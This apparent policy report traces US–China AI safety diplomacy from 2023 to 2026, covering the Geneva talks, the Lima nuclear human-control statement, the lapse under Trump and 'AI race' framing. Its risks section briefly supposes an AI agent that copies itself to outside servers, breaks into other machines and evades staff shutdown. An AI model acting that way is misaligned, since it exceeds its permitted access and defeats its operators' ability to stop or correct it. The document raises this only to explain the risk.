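# US–China AI safety talks and the idea of an AI race

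## What the talks are about and what "AI race" means

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since November 2023 their governments have talked on and off about the dangers of those systems. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that month to start a dialogue, and delegations met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Trump and Xi agreed on a new one in May 2026, and by the end of September it had a name and a promised alert line for AI incidents. Throughout, companies in the two countries have competed hard over models, chips and customers, in what politicians and newspapers often call the "AI race".

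An AI safety dialogue is about preventing harm from AI, such as harm caused by misuse, accidents or loss of control. Talks on trade in AI goods instead cover export controls (American rules that require a licence to sell or rent advanced AI chips and related technology to China) and complaints about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it cheaply gains much of that model's ability.

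The two kinds of talks are hard to keep separate in practice. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised both governments to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the discussions. But the new dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the September 2026 exchange was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

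### The risks on the agenda

Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to turn such models against it, so misuse is probably the easiest risk to agree on. A terrorist group without a trained virologist might, for example, use a model to design a pathogen that existing tests miss. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, lists such weapons in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), alongside cyberattacks that paralyse power grids and other infrastructure. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, make misuse harder to prevent because the developer cannot take them back.

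Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. Sullivan's example is a market crash that AI trading programs set off where banks have no firewalls between them. Loss of control is a more serious failure, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to probe the company's network for weaknesses, and the agent might copy itself to outside servers and keep breaking into other machines after staff try to shut it down.

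Military escalation is the danger that AI speeds up a confrontation until people can no longer stop it. Both countries' armed forces use AI to shorten the time between spotting a threat and responding to it. If a surveillance system near Taiwan classifies a drone's turn as an attack run and recommends fire, an officer may have only seconds to overrule it, and a similar system on the other side will be classifying the response. Governments have so far responded to this risk with human-control commitments, which are statements that people, not AI, will make a given type of military decision. The commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

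An AI failure can also look like an attack. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) points out that AI systems are so opaque that governments find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate strike. If a Chinese company's AI agent malfunctioned and knocked out hospital computers in Ohio, American investigators might trace the traffic to China within hours and still not know whether anyone had ordered it. The incident channel, the agreed line through which each government is to alert the other to serious AI incidents, is meant for such cases. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it a malfunction, so the channel will probably be most useful if both sides have already used it for small incidents and found each other's reports accurate.

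According to press reports cited by Fudan University, the US and Chinese governments were considering three agenda items before the May 2026 Beijing summit: failures and loss of control of frontier models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by non-state groups using open-source models.

Sullivan sees some merit in the common comparison between such talks and nuclear arms control, but thinks it fails in several ways. Inspectors can't count algorithms as they count missiles, let alone list everything a given algorithm can do. Nuclear power is fairly distinct from nuclear weapons, while a single AI model can both speed up medical research and help build a weapon. Competing private companies drive American AI development, so any arrangement has to include people other than diplomats. These difficulties help explain why MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange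 of technical practice, without negotiations, instead of a treaty.

### Who speaks for each government

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, delegates speak for their governments. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials and company staff, who can try out ideas without committing their countries to them. This is useful when the governments are not speaking. Talks that serving officials also attend in a private capacity are usually called Track 1.5. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but sees no substitute for direct contact between governments.

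Leadership of the talks has passed from foreign-policy officials to trade negotiators. In Geneva, a senior director of the National Security Council (the president's foreign-policy staff) and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who run the trade negotiations, took over. They met in New York on 20 September, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

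None of these people tests AI models for a living. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Within the American government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, knows the most about testing frontier models, but it works through voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot block a release. The ​roadmap also lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake, from the internet regulator to the armed forces, and finds none clearly empowered to evaluate models. Two presidents can therefore agree to talk and still have nobody to send who both understands the models and can commit the government. Asia Society thinks this may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, though it accepts that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental.

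The White House calls the new dialogue the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The White House is using Trump's preferred term for AI, whereas most researchers use "super intelligence" to mean a machine more intelligent than any person.

### Three races under one name

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win and the other will lose. The phrase "AI race" does not specify what the nations are competing for, and it is used for at least three contests. In one sentence, Sullivan writes of a race for leadership in military, intelligence and commercial applications and for the adoption of each country's models around the world.

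The AGI race is a race to be first to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the two sides could disagree about whether anyone had built it. People usually care who gets there first because such a system could itself do AI research, and a small lead might then grow quickly. For now, people measure the race by comparing models. Fudan University, drawing on Stanford's AI Index and a public leaderboard, puts the American lead in March 2026 at only 2.7%, though scores on today's tasks are a weak guide to who is closer to AGI.

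The adoption race is about spreading AI through the economy, into factories, hospitals and offices at home and, by extension, into other countries' markets. Scholars at Fudan University think the competition has long since shifted toward computing infrastructure and industrial use. Chinese state media and commentators judged the race in a similar way in July 2026. According to Asia Times, they argued that Washington feared losing its advantage because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South.

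In the military arms race, each side puts AI into weapons, intelligence and command systems because the other is doing so. This race has no defined end point. It also does not depend on AGI, since a drone that picks its own targets can run on a fairly small model.

A statement about "the race" can be true of one of these and false of another. The March figures support the claim that the United States is narrowly ahead in frontier models, but they don't show whose systems a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta will buy. The idea that whoever comes first wins for good might hold for AGI, if a system that improves itself pulls away from its rivals. It describes adoption poorly, because a hospital in Chengdu that reads scans faster takes nothing away from a hospital in Cleveland. Exporters do compete for the same foreign customers, but they can lose one year and win the next.

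The argument that matters most for diplomacy is that slowing down for safety lets the other side take the lead. This argument is strong in the AGI race, because the gap between the best models is a few per cent. It is much weaker in the adoption race, because companies could keep installing existing models during a pause in training larger ones. For some military questions, it has almost no force. For example, neither country would give up anything it wants by keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, and Sullivan doubts that any reasonable person would argue for the opposite.

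A government can also compete without framing the competition as a race. In a speech on 10 November 2026, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the rivalry to continue but also spoke of the need to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

### The claim under test

One explanation for how little the talks produced puts most of the weight on Washington. It took shape around the change of administration, and it combines a description, a forecast and a causal claim:

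- Coolness: Washington was cool to engaging China on AI safety.
- Forecast: the Trump administration, due to take office in January 2025, would be cooler still.
- Cost: race framing raises the political price of talking, so officials avoid talks that they might otherwise favour.

Evidence that Washington declined meetings Beijing proposed, or failed to hold follow-up rounds, would support the charge that it was cool towards the talks, while evidence that Beijing stalled American proposals would weaken it. Sullivan's account suggests that Beijing stalled. He describes Chinese officials as inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk and says the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate. He helped run the American policy and has a reason to blame Beijing for the delay, so Chinese accounts of the same months also matter.

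After the May 2026 summit, China's foreign ministry announced the new dialogue but the White House had not formally done so, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Asia Society took the missing statement as an early sign that American institutions were less ready. Silence is harder to interpret than a refusal, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government has no one suitable to send or does not want to take part.

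This report checks whether people made the forecast before January 2025 and whether it came true. The second question is simpler. Fudan University notes that the planned second round did not take place after Trump's return, and Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the talks planned for September 2026 as the first official AI dialogue under Trump. So the forecast held through 2025 and failed in 2026. The one small qualification for 2025 is that Trump and Xi listed AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan that October.

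A forecast can also come true for a different reason than the one behind it. Asia Society says the Geneva channel ended mainly because it was staffed by generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials, without institutions behind them that had technical knowledge and authority. Such a channel would have been fragile under any new president. A documented decision by Trump's officials to drop the talks would suggest that the new administration was less willing to talk, while unfilled posts and lost files would support Asia Society's explanation.

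The claim about cost is the hardest to test, because mistrust between the two countries could produce both the race language and the reluctance to talk. Evidence for it would include politicians who reject talks and give the race as their reason, or experiments in which people who read about a race become less willing to cooperate. Fudan University describes one American camp, which it associates with the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, as holding that China joins AI talks to buy time and catch up. For someone who believes that, every meeting helps the side that is behind. (The description comes from Chinese scholars summarising their American critics, who might put it differently.)

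Officials who cite the race as a reason to talk would be evidence against the idea that race framing discourages talks. Sullivan cites it outright. The former American officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) come close, since they value talks for what Washington could learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, and a firm believer in the race could accept that argument. In September 2026, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If that is typical, race framing may hinder binding limits more than talks, and counting meetings would miss most of its effect.

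### Official contacts, November 2023 to December 2026

The list below includes leaders' meetings at which AI was one subject among many. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave November 2026 as the date of the next AI exchange. The Chinese account of that month's summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention whether the exchange took place. Trump has since said Xi will attend the December summit of the G20, a group of large economies, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

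| Date | Place | Contact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco | Biden and Xi agree to open an AI dialogue | Fudan University |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Delegations hold the first official talks on AI | Fudan University |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Sullivan |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan | Trump and Xi list AI as an area for cooperation | Fudan University |
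| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to launch a new AI dialogue | Geopolitechs |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He discuss an alert system for AI incidents | Lim and Kok |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi establish the dialogue and agree on an incident channel | Xinhua |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Xi, meeting Trump, calls for closer coordination on AI safety risks | Xinhua |
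| 14–15 December 2026 | Miami | G20 summit, with Xi due to attend | Interfax |

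## The Geneva talks and the Lima statement, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Jake Sullivan told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, had prepared the proposal for the two presidents. If so, the talks began as a joint project rather than an American idea that Beijing merely accepted.

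The two governments described their agreement to hold AI talks differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among areas for cooperation, with no mention of risk or safety. Xi also complained at Woodside that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China. An American official preparing from the White House text would expect a meeting about dangers, while a Chinese official preparing from the ministry's text could expect one about AI in general, including China's access to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, called the AI agreement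 modest and noted that it was unclear what form the talks would take.

Chinese scholars had a different agenda in mind from the American one. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, available in English from CSIS, researchers at Tsinghua University saw some agreement on basic principles for military AI. But they expected the talks to get further on the social problems that AI creates for governments, and on using AI against crime and terrorism. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, described a similar gap in April 2024. As Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, the institute thought that Washington mainly wanted to discuss managing frontier models, while Beijing would prefer to discuss developing AI together.

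### The delegations in Geneva

The meeting took six months to arrange. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold it (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). On 14 May, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel.

Two technology-policy officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side, with colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the talks with Chhabra and Center. According to Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese summary, Yang's delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's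 central foreign affairs office.

Before the talks, an American official quoted in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) described them as an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI, especially advanced systems, with no particular results in mind. The Americans also planned to complain in person about China's use of AI in its military and security services. An official told Han that much of the world would find the American approach to AI more credible if Washington engaged seriously with China on safety. At the same briefing, officials ruled out joint research on frontier AI and any negotiation over the rules that protect American technology.

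Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Han that China had two motives for such discussions. Beijing thought it could gain insight and influence from them even if Washington refused to develop AI with it, and it wanted to look like a responsible power ready to lead on global rules.

These aims left the two sides with very little to trade. Washington had ruled out both joint development, which the Institute for China-America Studies thought Beijing preferred, and changes to the export controls Xi had protested at Woodside. It offered to discuss the dangers of advanced systems, a field in which American companies led, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what China would gain from that.

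### What the two governments reported

The governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own readout, an official summary of the meeting. The American readout is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese government's website carries an English version of the Chinese readout, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

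| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What the sides discussed | Their approaches to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, governance measures and the use of AI for economic and social development |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI sector |
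| Global rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Reason to keep talking | Open communication helps to manage competition responsibly | Both sides remain committed to what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |
| Military AI | No mention | No mention |

Each government left the other's complaint out of its own summary. The White House did not explain what it meant by "misuse". Geopolitechs says the White House was probably referring to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The briefing before the talks suggests it may also have meant military uses.

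The Geneva meeting appears to have had a general agenda, although MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military applications of AI. Neither readout mentions armed forces, weapons or nuclear command. Readouts leave things out, but the delegation lists support the same conclusion. Neither government listed its defence ministry, and both sent officials who deal with industry or commerce. When a reporter asked beforehand whether the nuclear issue would take priority, an American official told Martina and Hunnicutt that the United States expected to discuss "the full range of risks".

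Military subjects probably came up. American officials had said they would, and The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war. So the meeting was general, and nuclear risk seems to have been one of the few points on which the two delegations agreed.

### How the conversation went wrong

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. By their account, the Chinese delegates treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic matter and quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as another American attempt to hold China back. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

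The Chinese had some grounds for that view. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* describes what became known as the Sullivan doctrine, under which the United States tried to stay several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI. Sullivan, who was in charge of that effort, had also helped to set up the safety talks. Just before the meeting, Reuters reported that the Biden administration was planning "guardrails" around the most advanced American models. Diplomats often use that word for safety measures, but here it meant keeping the models away from China and Russia.

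Chinese commentators blamed Washington. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quotes Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, who accused the United States of turning AI into a weapon to preserve its advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences saw the plan to restrict models as a sign that American hardliners would not change their attitude. Neither scholar appears to have attended the talks, and Global Times is a state newspaper, so their remarks are better evidence of Beijing's public argument than of what the delegates said. Their remarks do fit the American description on one point, since the Chinese readout openly reports the protest over restrictions. The two sides disagree about whether export controls were a diversion from the subject or central to it.

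The 2026 article *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* gives a harsher account, in which unnamed sources say that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted its chip controls. It seems fairer to say that they were reluctant. A flat refusal is hard to reconcile with the two governments' readouts, which both report an exchange of views on AI risks. It also conflicts with the account by Sullivan, who has good reason to stress Chinese obstruction but still writes that both sides identified critical areas of risk for further work.

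The Americans made criticisms too, targeting China's use of AI as they had announced in advance. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that past efforts in general turned into "energetic airings of grievances" (*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). At least in their public accounts, both delegations aired grievances in Geneva.

### Technologists facing diplomats

MacCarthy and Schonander put much of the blame on a mismatch between the delegations. In their account, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. For example, if an American asked how China tests whether a model can help someone break into a power grid, an engineer might describe a method or admit that there isn't one. A diplomat responsible for the whole American relationship would be unable to describe a method and would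 probably turn to export controls, on which they would have instructions.

The two delegations were less different than that, however. Yang was a diplomat, but his delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The description of the American side is also doubtful, because Asia Society says that technical expertise was sorely lacking in Geneva. It adds that neither government put its arms-control officials in charge, although their job is to negotiate limits on dangerous technology with a rival. The main difference seems to have been that the American leaders worked on technology and security full time, while Yang's job was the relationship with the United States.

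Beijing appears to have chosen this arrangement on purpose. Geopolitechs suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks, while the American side wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. When China held AI talks with Britain in Beijing a year later, in May 2025, the head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department led the Chinese side, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator attended, as they had in Geneva. The foreign ministry may have handed AI to its arms-control department only after Geneva, but it is at least as likely that Beijing treated AI talks with Washington as a matter of American relations first.

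### Between Geneva and Lima

Whether the Geneva talks failed depends on the standard used. American officials had not promised any results, and the talks produced none. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that both governments said they were satisfied to have had the exchange. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced nothing significant and values it mainly for having taken place. The talks look worse as the start of a process, because the two governments never held a second round.

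Sullivan and Wang discussed a second round of AI talks when they met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold it "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions progress and next steps on "AI safety and risk" but no second round. This difference is weak evidence against the simplest version of the American story, in which Washington wanted to talk and Beijing kept stalling. It is weak because "an appropriate time" sets no date and readouts are selective.

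A week after the Geneva talks, and eight months before Trump's second inauguration, Manoj Harjani warned in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from Singapore's RSIS, that a Trump administration might suspend future AI talks altogether. Harjani expected such an administration to be more aggressive towards Chinese technology, but did not say how likely a suspension was.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

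Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also calls for developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) includes the nuclear commitment in almost the same words but omits the sentence on military AI. That sentence appears in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer account that the ministry's spokesperson published the same day. So Beijing accepted both points but gave the nuclear one more prominence.

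The negotiation took more than a year by Sullivan's account, so it must have begun before Woodside or very soon afterwards. At Lima he confirmed to reporters that the two sides had not had the agreement a year earlier (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the May 2024 Geneva session with producing a later agreement. On Sullivan's timeline, the negotiation was already under way by then, so Geneva can't have been the origin of the Lima text. The session may have helped, since the delegates found that both sides feared a computer-triggered nuclear war.

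China had resisted such commitments until then. The United States had made its own pledge in 2022, and in early May 2024 a State Department official urged China to match it. Zhao told Han that Chinese policy experts supported keeping people in control but that the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. A reporter at Sullivan's briefing in Lima recalled that China had declined only months before to sign a text agreed in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said reporters would have to ask the Chinese.

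Part of the leadership's reluctance may have come from the difference in arsenal size. RSIS cites estimates that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024 and the United States had 3,708. A government still building up its arsenal has reason to avoid nuclear talks that might turn to warhead numbers, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which he said is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which he said is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation.

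Russia was another obstacle. It had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and Sullivan writes that a bilateral deal with Washington would expose a difference between Moscow and Beijing. The format may also have made it easier for China to agree, though this is a guess. To join the Seoul text, China would have had to sign a document that other countries had already accepted. In Lima, Xi could state a principle as Biden's equal, and China could publish it in its own readout without signing anything.

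### What the statement leaves out

The sentence covers only the last step before a nuclear launch. It doesn't mention AI, although both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI.

Neither government defined its terms. "Human control" could mean that a president studies the evidence and chooses freely, or that an officer has ten seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation. The statement also does not provide for verification, and it is hard to see how it could, because an inspector would have to examine the software in the other country's most secret command systems.

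The Lima statement does not cover two important uses of AI. Early-warning systems detect missile launches and tell commanders whether an attack is under way. Decision-support systems compare the possible responses and recommend one. An AI early-warning system could mistake the launch of a weather satellite for an attack, and a decision-support system could then advise the president to fire before the missiles land. A president who followed that advice a few minutes later would still comply with the wording of the statement, because a human made the decision, even though everything the president knew came from machines.

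The general sentence on military AI might cover such systems, but it calls only for care and prudence, which any government can claim to exercise.

Sullivan told reporters that the White House would present the statement as an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. In their view, each country had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons regardless of what the other did, and the negotiation was about when and where to say so. The Biden administration had set a related prohibition in a national security memo the month before, which supports this reading. Because neither side wants to break a declaration of this kind, it is easy to keep, but it is also weak evidence that the two countries could stick to a limit that required them to give something up.

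### Why the narrow commitment got through

Sullivan told reporters he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. The statement was therefore partly a test of whether they could agree. It was easy for both governments to join because neither had to change its weapons, share secrets or slow down its companies.

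The wider agenda in Geneva was much more demanding. A discussion of limits on frontier models would eventually have had to address which models to limit, and the leading ones were American. An official who already suspected a trap would have expected any limit at the frontier to stop Chinese companies from catching up. The Lima statement had no such effect, because a ban on letting machines launch missiles does not preserve anyone's lead in AI.

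The Lima statement also didn't require the two governments to agree about the future of AI. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still worry about a faulty program in a missile base, but people who doubt that frontier models will become very powerful have little reason to negotiate about losing control of them. Nor did the statement require a counterpart who could test models, since two presidents have the authority to speak about nuclear launches.

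The Lima statement was not inevitable, given how long it took to reach. In mid-2026, Asia Society still regarded it as the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries.

### Rivalry, staffing and beliefs about AGI

Rivalry over chips probably did the most damage to the Geneva talks. China's lower estimate of the danger from AGI made it worse. Staffing mattered less during the talks than afterwards.

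Rivalry alone can't explain the outcome in Geneva, because it was just as strong in Lima. Xi criticised American technology restrictions there too, and attacked the "small yard, high fences" policy by name, yet the two sides still agreed on the nuclear sentence. The main change between May and November was the subject. Rivalry seems to have blocked proposals that could affect who leads in AI, while leaving room for the nuclear proposal, which could not.

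Race framing played an indirect part. Biden's officials spoke openly of competition but still met the Chinese delegation in Geneva. The idea of a race did help shape the policy of staying generations ahead, which led to export controls, and the Chinese delegation used its time to protest against them. Race framing may also have limited what the Americans could offer. On the press call before the talks, they stressed that they would neither collaborate on research nor negotiate over technology. They may have done so to head off critics at home who would see any cooperation as helping the other side, but this was also their policy, and the available accounts don't show which mattered more.

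Staffing explains the talks less well than it first appears to. Chinese engineers with the same instructions would also have had to raise export controls. And if Beijing put its North America department in charge because it saw the talks as part of a difficult relationship, the mismatch in staffing was partly a result of the rivalry. Staffing better explains why nothing followed, because the two sides had identified risks that needed more work, but neither had an office with both the knowledge and the authority to do it.

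The role of beliefs about AGI is the hardest to judge. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI was coming and would change everything. They therefore found loss of control rather abstract and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China. He thought Xi and Wang sincerely accepted the need for some cooperation but saw it as a long-term process. The Tsinghua researchers' preference for talking about social problems, crime and terrorism is consistent with this view.

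Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was either uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He points out that leading Chinese developers complain about their lack of computing power and that some have said they may never catch up. On this view, China was behind because it had too few chips, and acting indifferent to AGI was a convenient way to talk about chips instead.

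The delegates' behaviour fits both explanations, because officials would have put export controls first whether they sincerely thought that runaway AI was remote or were only pretending to think so. Later events don't settle the matter either. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, wrote that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had recently begun to speak publicly about AGI and to stress safety evaluation (Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). They may have changed their minds as models improved, or they may have become readier to say what they already thought, and they don't speak for the foreign ministry. The safest conclusion is that Chinese officials took the danger somewhat seriously in 2024, since their government had signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain the previous November, but were much more concerned about the chips they could not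 buy.

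## How the talks lapsed when the Trump administration took over, 2024–2025

When Trump won the election in November 2024, the official dialogue on AI consisted of one meeting in Geneva and an understanding that a second would follow "at an appropriate time". The Lima statement came less than two weeks after the election. The governments had not fixed a date for further talks, so the incoming administration could end the dialogue by not scheduling any.

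### What people expected

Most forecasts from the transition were about relations with China in general. In Reuters' *China-US talks on critical issues under threat as new Trump era looms*, diplomats and analysts in the region feared that Trump would cut the channels Biden and Xi had opened on defence, fentanyl, climate and the economy, a list that does not include AI. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Reuters that Beijing had a legitimate concern that such dialogues "could be stopped again".

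Specific predictions about AI were rarer. Harjani had made one in May 2024. In late December, *Trump’s Balancing Act with China on Frontier AI Policy*, published on the American law and policy website Just Security, said Trump and Xi were unlikely to prioritize an agreement on frontier AI, because the new administration was generally hawkish and models in both countries were growing more powerful.

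The same Just Security article also gives reasons why a deal-making president might talk more. Richard Nixon's reputation as a hawk allowed him to open relations with China in 1972, and Trump might have similar freedom. In 2018 Trump dropped a seven-year ban on American sales of parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in return for concessions that included a $1.4 billion fine. On 18 December 2024 he suggested that the two countries could "work together to solve all of the world's problems". Elon Musk, arguably his most influential adviser on AI, put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. The article still calls a deal unlikely, but says that security worries and business interests might bring one about.

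China-US Focus reported the more hopeful view that China could have "an honest dialogue" with Trump because his team cared more about developing the AI industry and tended to simplify questions of risk. Such talks might have suited Beijing, which by some accounts had wanted to discuss development in Geneva, but they might have included little discussion of safety.

Sullivan told The Wire China in 2026 that he had thought both a "grand bargain" and almost unlimited escalation were possible. This has little value as a forecast, because he described it a year after the event and almost any outcome would have fit so wide a range.

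### The advice Trump's team received

In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Sullivan recalls telling the incoming team that they "should really pick up that dialogue" with China on AI. He found their view of AI "far more laissez-faire" and thought they were not particularly interested. He gave this account in May 2026, when events had made his advice look good, and he was describing people who had dropped his policy.

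According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Sullivan urged Mike Waltz, Trump's choice for national security adviser, to talk regularly with his Chinese counterpart and keep an "open channel of communication" with Beijing. On 13 January 2025, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He said that China and Russia would be easy answers, but pointed instead to the speed at which AI was going to transform the world (Washington Examiner, *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, 2025).

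Three days before leaving office, Sullivan called Axios to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he thought Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, much as governments had done for nuclear weapons. The column adds that Biden's senior officials said bluntly in private that their main aim was to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The people who advised Trump's team to keep talking to China therefore also passed on the idea of an AI race.

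Some of Trump's circle also distrusted those people. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist closely involved in the transition and its AI policy, called his discussions with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying" and feared that its officials would stifle AI start-ups. Advice from them about the dangers of AI was unlikely to persuade him.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

On 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress, published its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

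The proposal would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give a "DX" rating to goods that the AI industry needs, so that the project received national priority. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is a higher bar than doing any intellectual task a person can, and the recommendation includes no test for it.

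The recommendation did not result from Trump's victory. The report covers information up to 11 October, before the election, and all twelve members approved it in what the Commission called a bipartisan consensus, though one of them, Jacob Helberg, later became an under secretary of state under Trump. In February 2025, Axios (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, while neither the administration nor Congress planned much regulation of AI.

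A government can race for a technology and still talk to its rival about accidents, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. But a crash programme for AGI would have made it hard for an American delegate to propose limits on the most advanced models, because the government would have been paying companies to build AGI as fast as possible. The Commission can only advise, so its report is better evidence of attitudes in Washington than of why the talks stopped.

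### A channel tied to a few posts

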